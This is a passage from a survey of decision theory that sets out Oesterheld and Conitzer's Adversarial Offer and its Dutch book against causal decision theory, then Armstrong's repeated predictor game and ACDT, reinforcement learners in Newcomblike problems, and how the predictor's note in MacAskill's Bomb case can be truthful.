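The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 + p₀ and so is at least 1. They can't both be below one half. For at least one box, then,

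U(buy) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

You know that she filled at least one of the boxes, so whatever credences you assign, at least one box will look worth buying.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₀ | U(buy B1) | U(buy B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −$0.25 | $1.25 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The second row shows the beliefs of someone who expects to buy B1. He agrees with the seller that B1 is a bad purchase, but B2 now looks excellent to him. If he switches to B2, he has the same reason to switch back. Once he has bought either box, he thinks it is empty with probability 0.75 and worth less than the dollar he paid, so he regrets the purchase, as he could have foreseen before making it.

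A causal theorist can answer that people who decline also make a mistake, since the seller has probably left them two full boxes and they could have had $3 for $1. That is true, but the buyer still lacks the two-boxer's excuse. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have got even less by taking only that box, whereas the buyer could have kept his dollar whatever the seller had put in the boxes.

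### Paying to avoid the offer

EDT and CDT disagree about which expectations should guide a choice, so a loss "in expectation" is not an entirely neutral standard for judging between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case to a Dutch book, a series of trades that a person accepts one at a time and that together guarantee him a loss. Letting the buyer return his box for a small fee would not be enough, because a causal chooser who foresaw the return might not buy the box in the first place. They instead add a choice before the sale.

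The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, before the buyer is offered the two boxes on Tuesday, she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

He could refuse on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday and lose nothing. But a buyer who knows he follows CDT also knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday, he can't yet choose whether to make that purchase, so he treats it as a future event and estimates its result as an onlooker would: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Losing $0.20 is better than an expected loss of $0.25, so he pays and is certain to lose 20 cents.

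Someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the trouble comes from Tuesday's choice. They respond to the objection that the seller in a genuine Dutch book should know no more than the buyer by noting that a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller would never need to look inside.

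Spencer uses the Frustrater similarly in *An argument against causal decision theory*. In Two Rooms, you receive $35 if you enter the first room and face the Frustrater if you enter the second. Someone who knows she follows CDT expects that she would pick an empty box in the second room, so she enters the first for $35, although she could have taken the $40 envelope in the second. Spencer calculates that even if the predictor were much less reliable, the second room would be worth only $26 to her.

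Spencer bases his objection on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle, which is different from MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose one decision includes an option that you know would pay $40, and another pays $35 whatever you do. Under this principle, a rational person prefers to face the first decision, because she can count on herself to choose well. Spencer accepts that the causal chooser has good reason to avoid the second room, to protect herself from what she would do there. He criticizes the disposition that makes this protection necessary.

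### How accurate must the seller be?

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies, starting with the claim that nobody could predict a causal chooser well enough. The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. She knows that he will buy one of the boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + ε and puts $x in the box she thinks he won't buy. He buys if x/2 is more than $1, and he loses money on average if (½ − ε)x is less than $1. Both conditions hold for any x between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε).

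| Seller's accuracy | x must be above $2 and below | Example | Buyer's expected loss | CDT's estimate of his profit is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.04 | $2.02 | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 60% | $2.50 | $2.25 | 10 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 75% | $4.00 | $3.00 | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| 90% | $10.00 | $5.00 | 50 cents | $1.50 |

People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, even though they try hard not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. They also imagine a buyer that is a deterministic computer program, which a seller with its source code can predict perfectly. They find it unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program could not follow CDT.

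### Tossing a coin

The buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how it will land, he picks a full box at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the toss, because under CDT it is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better box alone. The toss can at most tie with buying a box directly, and a causal decision theorist who breaks ties alphabetically will always buy B1 and lose money. If one box always contained an extra cent, there might not even be a tie.

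The seller could defend herself against coin-tossing by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts it. But a buyer who follows CDT may then think that she expected a toss, conclude that both boxes are empty and keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that she watch him and remove the money if she sees him choose at random. Tossing the coin then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so under CDT he should not toss it, and he faces the original case again.

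This seller has to observe how the buyer decides as well as predict what he will buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer think observing is no less realistic than predicting. Even if they are wrong, the simpler scheme works on a causal decision theorist who doesn't use a coin to decide.

Arif Ahmed had already used an unpredictable coin against CDT in 2014. In his version of Death in Damascus, the man can toss a magic coin that sends him to one of the two cities, and Death cannot foresee the result. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin, and should even pay to do so. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, disagrees. If Death is waiting in the city the man would otherwise choose, the coin raises his chance of survival from 0 to 0.5, but if Death is in the other city, it lowers the chance from 1 to 0.5. At equilibrium the man thinks these cases are equally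 likely, so Solomon sees no reason to prefer the coin, although an onlooker who knew Death's record of accurate predictions would still tell the man to toss it.

### Whether the case is relevant

A causal theorist might grant that the scheme is possible but reply that CDT isn't meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They have little to say against the reply, but they doubt that many decision theorists will want to use it, because Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show why we need CDT.

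Spencer and Wells also give an everyday example with the same structure as the Frustrater, but in which nobody is trying to outwit the agent. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. He knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other much slower, but not which is which. He believes that other commuters think as he does, so whichever highway he chooses is probably the slow one.

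### Defending the loss

Causal theorists have mostly focused on the opt-out case, where they can say that an agent who decides at two different times cannot always coordinate with himself. Causal choosers would precommit to one box in Newcomb's problem but later take both, and evidential choosers would do the same if the boxes were transparent. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in both cases the chooser's situation changes between the two decisions. The causal chooser loses his influence over the prediction, and the evidential chooser sees the money. The buyer's situation doesn't change in a comparable way between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. His view changes only because Tuesday's purchase has become his present choice.

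In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces such losses to the idea that people have a special perspective on acts they are considering, from which they can ignore evidence that any observer would use. His best-known example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. After you choose, but before anyone opens the box, you must bet on whether the predictor foresaw your choice. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

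| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal theorist who trusts the predictor will bet that she was right. Knowing he will bet this way, he takes one box if he thinks she expected one and both if he thinks she expected both, so his two choices put him in the first or third row. But in each column, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed argues that if causal theorists reject one-boxing because another act would certainly have paid more, they should reject these pairs of choices for the same reason.

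Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that you should make the best choice you can in the decision you currently face. He argues that you don't control your later bet when you choose the boxes, so you should treat it like another person's act. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. That better result requires his partner to act differently too, so it doesn't show that a prisoner's own betrayal was a mistake. Schwarz thinks the same is true of the two stages of Newcomb Insurance.

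Schwarz's follow-up post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, describes a version in which more control makes you worse off. You may now toss a coin to choose your boxes, and the predictor can't foresee the result. If you could settle both stages in advance, the only plan you could rationally choose would be to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If you instead decide one stage at a time, you can take one box, bet that she was right and collect $125. This relies on Schwarz's preferred form of CDT, which selects the best equilibrium. So we can't assume that we should judge choices from the standpoint of someone choosing a whole plan.

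Spencer criticises CDT but accepts this kind of defence. In his version of Ahmed's case, a causal chooser may lose $15 for certain when another sequence of choices would have gained him $25 for certain, and Spencer finds nothing irrational in this. The chooser at the first stage and the same chooser at the second can be in a prisoner's dilemma because they have different evidence about the prediction. But Spencer denies that this excuses the choice in Two Rooms. Suppose the chooser thinks that A and B are equally likely to hold the $100. By CDT's standard, entering the second room and taking a box is then worth $50 at both stages, against $35 for the first room. She takes the $35 even though her valuations at the two stages agree. The opt-out case has the same structure, because on both Monday and Tuesday the buyer values at least one purchase at $0.50 or more when she evaluates it as an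 option.

Gallow gives a more general defence in *Escaping the Cycle*. He rejects orthodox CDT but accepts its advice in some choices between two options, and that advice can lose you money. There are three boxes, ordered A, B, C and back to A. The predictor put $100 in the box after the one she expected you to take, and a bill for $100 in the remaining box. She is right 80 percent of the time, and her errors are split evenly between the other two boxes. You ask an assistant to take A for you. The assistant rules out C and offers to take B instead if you pay him $60.

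Whether you end up with A or B, there is now only a 10 percent chance that she expected C. If she did, A is better by $200. Otherwise, B is better by $100. On average, B is better by 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, so you pay the $60. You would have paid to switch whichever box you had named first, and you lose $60 on average each time, even though you could have had the second box for free.

Gallow admits that he can't blame this loss on poor surroundings. He calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". A person who can't bind his future self can ruin himself through a series of rational choices, just as shepherds who each act sensibly can ruin a shared pasture.

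Oesterheld and Conitzer answer such defences by noting that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books, so it would be odd to accept those arguments but reject Dutch books against causal decision theory. They agree that we should be careful about judging theories by sequences of choices. But the original Adversarial Offer involves only one choice, so the buyer can't attribute his expected loss of 25 cents to a lack of coordination with his later self.

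### Amending CDT

Some causal theorists would rather change the theory but keep its advice in Newcomb's problem. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because none of the three options is ratifiable. Someone confident that he will buy one box prefers the other, and someone confident that he will buy neither thinks both are probably full, so he prefers to buy one. If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, using it to choose a box becomes the only ratifiable option. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she expects a toss, that option isn't ratifiable either.

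Another amendment, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, tells the buyer to follow on Tuesday the policy he would have bound himself to on Monday. He no longer pays $0.20 to cancel the sale, because buying nothing on either day is certain to cost him less. But he still buys a box if the problem consists only of Tuesday's sale. Policy-CDT can also give undue weight to trivial earlier choices. Suppose a predictor scans you on Friday and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If you also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the problem starts before the scan, and policy-CDT tells you to take one box. Few causal theorists would accept that having to make the peppermint decision could change how many boxes you should take.

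Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. The buyer might have a set of credences for each forecast instead of a single one, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 probably is. If he judges each option by the least favourable credence in the set, he buys neither box. Under the same rule, he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing dominates. Borchert, who uses imprecise credences to defend CDT against the Frustrater, thinks his considerations also apply to Adversarial Offer. One difficulty is that declining is evidence that the seller filled both boxes, so to go on declining, the buyer has to keep the pessimistic credences in his set even when he expects to decline.

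Solomon appeals to risk aversion instead. He uses Lara Buchak's rule, which starts from an option's worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of doing better. In one example, a probability of p gets the weight p². Suppose you are 50 percent confident that the Frustrater expected you to take the envelope, and 25 percent confident for each box. Each box is then worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, less than the $40 envelope. Solomon concludes that the intuition favouring the envelope reflects ordinary caution, which causal theorists can accept or explain away. Someone who expects to take the envelope will also enter the second room in Spencer's case.

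Solomon acknowledges that this advice is still unstable. If you become sure the predictor expected you to take the envelope, you also become sure that each box holds $50, and the boxes look better again. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, the chooser in his example ends up indifferent between the three options and about 85 percent confident that she will take the envelope.

The same weighting helps less in Adversarial Offer. If the buyer is sure that the seller expected him to buy a box but has no idea which, each box is worth 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to him, so he declines. Once he expects to decline, he should be 75 percent confident that she filled both boxes. If he splits the remaining 25 percent evenly between her having expected him to buy B1 and B2, each box contains money with probability 0.875 and is worth about $1.30 to him, even after the risk weighting.

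### Giving up CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They think causal theorists must either amend the theory substantially or give up its central principle that you should never choose a dominated act when you can't influence the states. Adversarial Offer doesn't by itself refute that principle, because no option in it dominates another.

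Spencer and Wells argue against the principle. In their variant of the Frustrater, you press a white or a black button, and $100 is in the box connected to the button the predictor did not expect you to press. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time about right-handed presses but only 50 percent of the time about left-handed ones. For either button, using your right hand is better by $5 whatever she predicted. But on average, people who use their right hands make $15 and people who use their left hands make $50. Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand, which means choosing a dominated act.

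They nevertheless take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On their view, the causal standard applies only when you can know both which act you will choose and that it is best by that standard. A two-boxer can know both, but a person facing the Frustrater can't, because as soon as she expects to take a box, another option looks better. This explains why they treat the cases differently, but Borchert and Spencer later combined the two problems in *Newcomb, Frustrated* to show how difficult it is to reconcile two-boxing with taking the envelope.

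EDT avoids a loss in Adversarial Offer, but Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which its followers predictably do worse than causal choosers, and argues that we could find such a case for almost any pair of theories. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows that, under the assumptions behind these objections, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem. Ian Wells had argued against EDT with a sequence in which its followers end up poorer than causal choosers. Gallow says that anyone who excuses the causal chooser's $60 losses must also give up Wells's argument.

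## Playing the same predictor again and again (2020 onwards)

The buyer in Adversarial Offer expects to profit from a purchase that loses him money on average. If he faced the same offer every week, we might expect him to learn from his losses and stop buying. In January 2020, Stuart Armstrong described a game, "Predictors exist", in which he thought a causal chooser would keep losing forever.

### Zero, one or leave

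In each round you say "zero", "one" or "leave". If you leave, the game ends. If you say a number, the predictor forecasts which number it is. If her forecast matches your choice, you lose 1 and play another round. If it doesn't, you gain 3 and the game ends. You can't make a random choice that she couldn't foresee.

Let p be your credence that she forecasts "zero" in this round. Counting this round alone, CDT gives:

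U(zero) = 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

U(one) = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

These add up to 2 whatever p is, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Leaving is worth 0, so CDT favours saying a number.

Now suppose that she is right with probability q in every round and that you never leave. Let V be your average result. With probability q you lose 1 and are back where you started, and otherwise you gain 3:

V = q(V − 1) + 3(1 − q)

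V = 3 − q/(1 − q)

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the average number of rounds you lose before you win one.

| Predictor's accuracy q | Average number of lost rounds | Average result if you never leave |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +2 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 |
| 99% | 99 | −96 |

If she is never wrong, the game never ends.

If you follow EDT, you leave once you have enough evidence that she can predict you. Suppose you start 10 percent confident that she is 99 percent accurate and 90 percent confident that she is guessing. After three matches, you are 46 percent confident that she is accurate. You expect another match with probability 0.73, just under the break-even point of 0.75, so you play again. After a fourth match, that probability rises to 0.81 and you leave, having lost 4.

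### What a causal chooser can learn

Armstrong concluded that a causal chooser can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting *him*, although he can easily learn that she is good at predicting other people. This is too strong as a claim about belief, because after fifty lost rounds a causal chooser can be confident that he will lose the next one whichever number he says. He would even bet on it with a bystander, just as Stalnaker's two-boxer would bet against finding the million. But he can infer from his losses only that her forecasts match his choices, not which number she will forecast next. Under CDT, his choice depends only on which number he expects her to forecast, so knowing that he is predictable doesn't help him choose.

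In 2026, Armstrong gave a version that separates this problem from the order of events. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs her forecasting program before the chooser acts, runs an identical program afterwards, and then looks at what the chooser took. Suppose she uses the second run to decide whether to fill the box. A causal chooser expects the two runs to agree, because the same calculation gives the same answer whenever it is done. But when he considers taking one box instead of two, he holds both runs fixed and changes only his act. So he still takes both boxes, even though the second run comes after his choice.

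Armstrong says that such a chooser cannot model all three as giving the same answer. More exactly, he can expect them to agree, but when he compares his options, he can't assume that they would agree under each one. The example also depends on the second run using data from before the choice. If the predictor examined him again after he chose, his choice would affect what she found, and CDT would favour one box.

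The claim that he would play for ever needs further qualification because the estimate of +1 ignores later rounds. Suppose he knows that he will keep playing if he doesn't leave now, and that the predictor is 99 percent accurate. Like the buyer on Monday thinking about Tuesday's sale, he estimates his later play as an onlooker would, at −96. A match now therefore means an expected total loss of 97. If he thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, playing is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 97 = −47, so CDT tells him to leave. If he expects to leave after this round, playing is worth 1 and he plays. A causal chooser who looks ahead can therefore escape a long losing run, but he will still play any round that he expects to be his last, losing 0.96 on average.

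### Blaming the model of the world

Some of Armstrong's readers thought he was wrong to blame CDT. One argued that a decision theory takes a model of the world as given and selects an act, so a failure to learn must be a fault in the model. He imagined a causal chooser who leans towards "one", realises that the predictor will have foreseen this, leans towards "zero", and then realises the same thing again. The chooser sees that his estimate will never settle and walks away. The reader added that the difficulty doesn't depend on CDT, because even with nothing at stake, anyone who tried to name the number that a perfect predictor would not forecast would get stuck in the same way.

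Armstrong answered that the causal chooser starts with an accurate model and then makes it inaccurate by removing the link between his choice and the forecast. The chooser would do better with a false model in which his choice caused the forecast.

The reader later found that he had been thinking of a version of CDT that requires ratifiable choices, or deliberation to equilibrium as James Joyce recommends. But this version doesn't make the player leave either, because none of the player's three options is ratifiable, just as in Adversarial Offer. In Joyce's equilibrium, the player thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, so choosing either number is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, and he plays. He needs an extra rule to make him leave, such as leaving whenever no option is ratifiable.

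Another reader suggested that a sensible causal chooser would see that the forecast comes from his intention and would control his intention instead. This works if he can still change his intention before the predictor examines him, in which case he is precommitting, but it doesn't help once she has made her forecast.

### Learning new arrows

Armstrong proposed a repair later the same month in *ACDT*, short for "(a)causal decision theory". It uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Standard CDT erases every arrow leading into your decision, so that you treat your choice as if it came from outside. ACDT also adds possible arrows from your decision to everything else in the diagram, including earlier events. You then use experience to find out which diagram predicts events most accurately, and choose by CDT as if that diagram were the true one. Armstrong takes no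 position on whether an added arrow represents an influence on the past or a predictor with a good model of you.

In "Predictors exist", an ACDT chooser finds after a few rounds that a diagram with an arrow from his number to the forecast fits best. He concludes from it that any number he says will match the forecast, so he leaves. In Newcomb's problem, he takes one box if he has already tried both acts a few times. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of himself, he notices that they always do the same thing, and he cooperates.

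So far, EDT and ACDT lead to the same choices. They differ in XOR blackmail, where an EDT chooser pays the predictor who wrote to her about termites. According to Armstrong, she in effect acts as if there were a causal arrow from her payment to the termites. An ACDT chooser considers this arrow and another from his decision to the sending of the letter. With enough experience, he learns that only the second improves his predictions, and he refuses to pay.

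If he counts only the years when a letter came, he makes the same misleading comparison as an EDT chooser, and the causal arrow from paying to the termites looks accurate. He must also count the years without a letter to see that paying has no effect on the termites.

Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same difficulty. Armstrong says an ACDT chooser will learn to pay the driver. But everyone who gets to choose in the city has already been rescued, whether or not he pays. To learn the connection between paying and being rescued, the chooser would have to compare how often drivers pick him up in periods when he pays and in periods when he doesn't, which means learning the effects of a policy.

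Armstrong acknowledges this limit in a case called counterfactual mugging. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid after tails. An ACDT chooser refuses to pay, because he makes no decision when the coin lands heads, so there is nothing to draw an arrow from. Armstrong suggests drawing the arrows from the chooser's policy instead.

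Learning is also slow under ACDT. It may take many examples to make an unusual arrow credible, and a chooser who has only watched other people must first learn that their results are evidence about his own. He can start with beliefs that favour such arrows, but then his choice depends largely on those beliefs rather than on what he has learned. Without feedback he learns nothing, so playing Newcomb's problem a thousand times would not teach him to take one box if he never found out whether the box was full.

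### Programs that learn by trial and error

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when ordinary reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards, face predictors. Each program keeps an estimate of each act's reward, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In these environments, the reward depends on both the program's act and its policy, which here includes the probability that it takes each act.

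Self-driving cars illustrate the difference. If a car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days those were, and caution would seem safe and seem to add little time to journeys. But once drivers know such cars are always cautious, they cut in front of them, and the journeys take much longer.

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability x with which the program takes one box, and she fills the opaque box with probability x. The average rewards are:

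One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

The program's own average: x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of x, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. A program that keeps comparing the two acts moves towards two-boxing and ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues consider any program that eventually takes only the acts it estimates to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. They prove that any policy it settles on is ratifiable, meaning that no other act would earn more while the predictor expects that policy. A program that stops experimenting can settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. For example, it may go on taking one box because it never learns that two-boxing would have earned more.

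The result depends on the predictor knowing only the program's probabilities. If she foresees each act with fixed accuracy, as in most versions of Newcomb's problem, an ordinary learner learns to one-box because it pays better. It would leave Armstrong's game for the same reason. So the same learning method can lead to EDT's choice or to CDT's, depending on whether the predictor foresees the program's acts or only its probabilities. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while others read the probabilities in its source code.

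A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the two cities, which lets you survive half the time. A common kind of program, called ε-greedy, almost always takes the act it currently rates best and occasionally tries another, so it can never settle on an even mixture. As it experiments less and less, Death nearly always predicts its choice correctly.

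"Softmax" programs do better, because they make an act more likely the better it looks and become decisive only gradually. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of the case in which going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They tried many speeds of becoming decisive, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each. The program reliably found this mixture if it became decisive slowly enough.

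But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which even slow softmax programs almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy takes each act a third of the time, and whenever a program comes close to that policy, what it learns from experience moves it away. They suspect that something similar happens in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 1, a loss costs 10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the program. In their experiments, both kinds of program kept switching between moves. Always playing rock would have drawn every game, which is the best possible average, but it isn't ratifiable because paper beats an opponent who always plays rock.

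Learners can also get stuck in a self-fulfilling pattern. Suppose the opponent again copies the program's probabilities, and the program earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, like boxes A and B. A program that has settled on *b* earns nothing when it occasionally tries *a*, so it stays with *b* and earns half of what it could.

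### Reasons to trust a predictor

If you meet a predictor only once, you must rely on the predictor's record with other people. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) excludes repeated play from Newcomb's problem because you might then choose with later predictions in mind. He asks how a real predictor could be accurate, and how you could have good reason to believe that it was.

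Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as where they were born or whether they have studied philosophy. Suppose that 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent do. If she predicts the majority choice in each group, she correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If she sometimes predicts one box for members of the first group, she can correctly predict 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. That accuracy is far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT starts to favour one box.

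The predictor first has to find out how people choose when they believe she is accurate, but she has no record to show them yet. In Neal's solution, she bribes people to vouch for a false record, watches what the next participants do, and revises the accuracy she claims until she can actually achieve it. After she has made enough honest predictions, later participants have a true belief about her accuracy and true evidence for it.

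You also need reason to think that her accuracy extends to you. If she asked you only whether you study philosophy, and you know that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, you can work out her forecast before you choose. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about it. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70 percent of the time overall, but you know privately that you are among the one in five people she doesn't track. If you start with no idea how people in each group choose, you should be only 56 percent confident that she was right about you.

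Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99 percent, would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts in detail, because your choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes back to you or your pencil breaks. If such a simulation would be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real participant. Neal thinks CDT then favours taking one box, as long as you want the real participant to have the money even if you are the simulation. With an even chance of being either, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

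The same uncertainty about whether he is the simulation doesn't help a causal chooser in Armstrong's game. The simulation's number becomes the forecast. Whether he is the simulation or the real player, he wants his number to differ from the other's and treats the other's choice as fixed, so one of the numbers still looks worth at least 1 to him.

Neal raises another difficulty for cases in which CDT's advice is unstable. In Newcomb Insurance, a causal chooser who tries to settle both stages in advance may keep changing his mind until his time runs out. His final choice then depends on exactly when that happens, and Neal thinks that nobody could predict it with even 80 percent accuracy without a simulation. If Neal is right, the same may be true of a person who vacillates in Armstrong's game, where playing is a losing proposition only if the predictor is more than 75 percent accurate. The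 objection is weaker against Adversarial Offer, where the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance, and it does not apply if the chooser is a deterministic program whose code the seller can read.

### Bomb with more than one round

Repeated play can give you evidence of the predictor's accuracy, let your current choice influence her later predictions, or earn you a reputation. Each of these would affect Bomb differently. The original bomb kills anyone who sets it off, which prevents further rounds, so suppose that setting it off costs you $1,000 instead.

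MacAskill's predictor makes one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions. By a standard rule in statistics, you would need to see about 3 × 10²⁴ predictions without a mistake to be 95 percent confident, from her track record alone, that her error rate is that low. If eight billion people each faced her once a second, this would take about 12 million years.

You might learn little even from a perfect record, because both forecasts in Bomb are self-fulfilling. Suppose the predictor has no skill and tosses a coin to decide whether to plant a bomb. People who see the bomb pay for Right, people who see an empty box take Left, and every "forecast" comes true. A commenter on Bomb made the same point by imagining people who always do what the predictor said they would, since any predictor would have a perfect record with them.

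To test whether the predictor is only tossing a coin, you would have to resolve to take Left whatever you see. If she is, you will find a bomb in about half the rounds, and the chance of finding none in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. After ten rounds without a bomb, how confident you should be that she isn't tossing a coin also depends on your initial suspicions. If you always pay for Right when you see a bomb, you never run this test.

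The result of the test matters only under FDT, since CDT and EDT recommend Right to anyone who sees the bomb. If the bomb does $1,000 of damage, always taking Left costs less on average than paying $100 each time, as long as the predictor makes fewer than one mistake in ten.

Suppose the predictor always expects you to repeat your previous choice, so your act influences her later forecasts. You took Right last time, so there is a bomb in Left. If you keep taking Right, you pay $100 in this round and every later one. If you take Left now, you lose $1,000, but she will leave Left empty from then on and you can keep taking it for free. With ten or more rounds to come after this one, Left is cheaper overall, so CDT recommends it. This reasoning doesn't apply if the bomb is lethal, because you wouldn't survive to benefit in later rounds.

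This kind of predictor doesn't hurt a causal chooser in Armstrong's game either. If the predictor always forecasts the chooser's last number, the chooser soon notices, says the other number and collects 3.

Your reputation depends on what other people know about your choices, so it can matter even if the bomb kills you. Suppose that predictors who hear of your death would stop planting bombs for your relatives, which would save each relative $100. If you value your life at $10 million and your relatives' money as much as your own, CDT would recommend Left only if more than 100,000 relatives benefited. MacAskill's original case rules out both the investment and the reputation. You still have the predictor's past record, but how much you can learn from it depends on what the earlier choosers saw before they chose.

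## What the note in Bomb can truthfully say (2019–2026)

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* doesn't specify whether the predictor in Bomb forecast your choice without a note or your choice after reading her note. FDT recommends Left to someone who has read the note only if the predictor forecast how that person would respond to it.

Heighn defends FDT again in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, where a commenter would choose based on the note's wording. If the predictor wrote that she expected Right no matter what notes she showed, the commenter would conclude that she was malfunctioning and take Right. If she wrote that she expected someone told about a bomb to take Right, the commenter would take Left, to influence what she predicts about people who get that note.

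### Four ways to respond to a note

Suppose the boxes are closed, so the note is your only evidence. (An open box works like a note that cannot be false.) The predictor always leaves one of two notes, "Left, no bomb" or "Right, bomb in Left". The first word is her forecast of what you will do after reading the note. She plants a bomb if and only if she writes the second note, so you can rely on what you read about the bomb. Her forecast may be wrong, and a note is *truthful* only if you do what she forecast.

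With two possible notes and two boxes, there are four policies:

| Policy | On reading "Left, no bomb" | On reading "Right, bomb in Left" | Truthful notes | Cost after a truthful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Left | Left | "Left, no bomb" | $0 |
| Always Right | Right | Right | "Right, bomb in Left" | $100 |
| Take the predicted box | Left | Right | both | $0 or $100 |
| Take the other box | Right | Left | neither | none possible |

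CDT and EDT choosers take the box predicted in the note, because either note makes that box the better choice. Both notes are therefore self-fulfilling, and the predictor decides whether the choosers pay by choosing which note to write. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the general point that a predictor who tells you her forecast can control you by selecting among the forecasts you would make true.

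Defenders of Left usually assume that people who take Right when warned of a bomb will pay $100, but whether they do depends on which note the predictor prefers to write. Suppose some readers take whichever box the note says she predicted, and she writes them the bomb note with probability *r*. Their policy costs $100 × *r* on average and carries no risk of death, because whichever note they get will turn out true. Always taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ × L on average, where L is the dollar value of your life. If L is $10 million, the two policies cost the same when *r* is 10⁻¹⁹, and always taking Left is cheaper in advance when *r* is higher. But if the predictor writes "Left, no bomb" whenever she can do so truthfully, these readers never get the bomb note, so you gain nothing from being willing to take Left when warned of a bomb.

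Someone who always takes Left reads the bomb note only when the predictor has made a mistake. The note is then honest, since the predictor did expect Right and the bomb is in Left, but it is not truthful.

Nobody has a reason to want the contrarian policy of taking whichever box the predictor did not predict. A contrarian pays $100 to avoid an empty box and burns to death when warned of the bomb. But he makes the predictor wrong whichever note she leaves, so no predictor could have an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴ with him.

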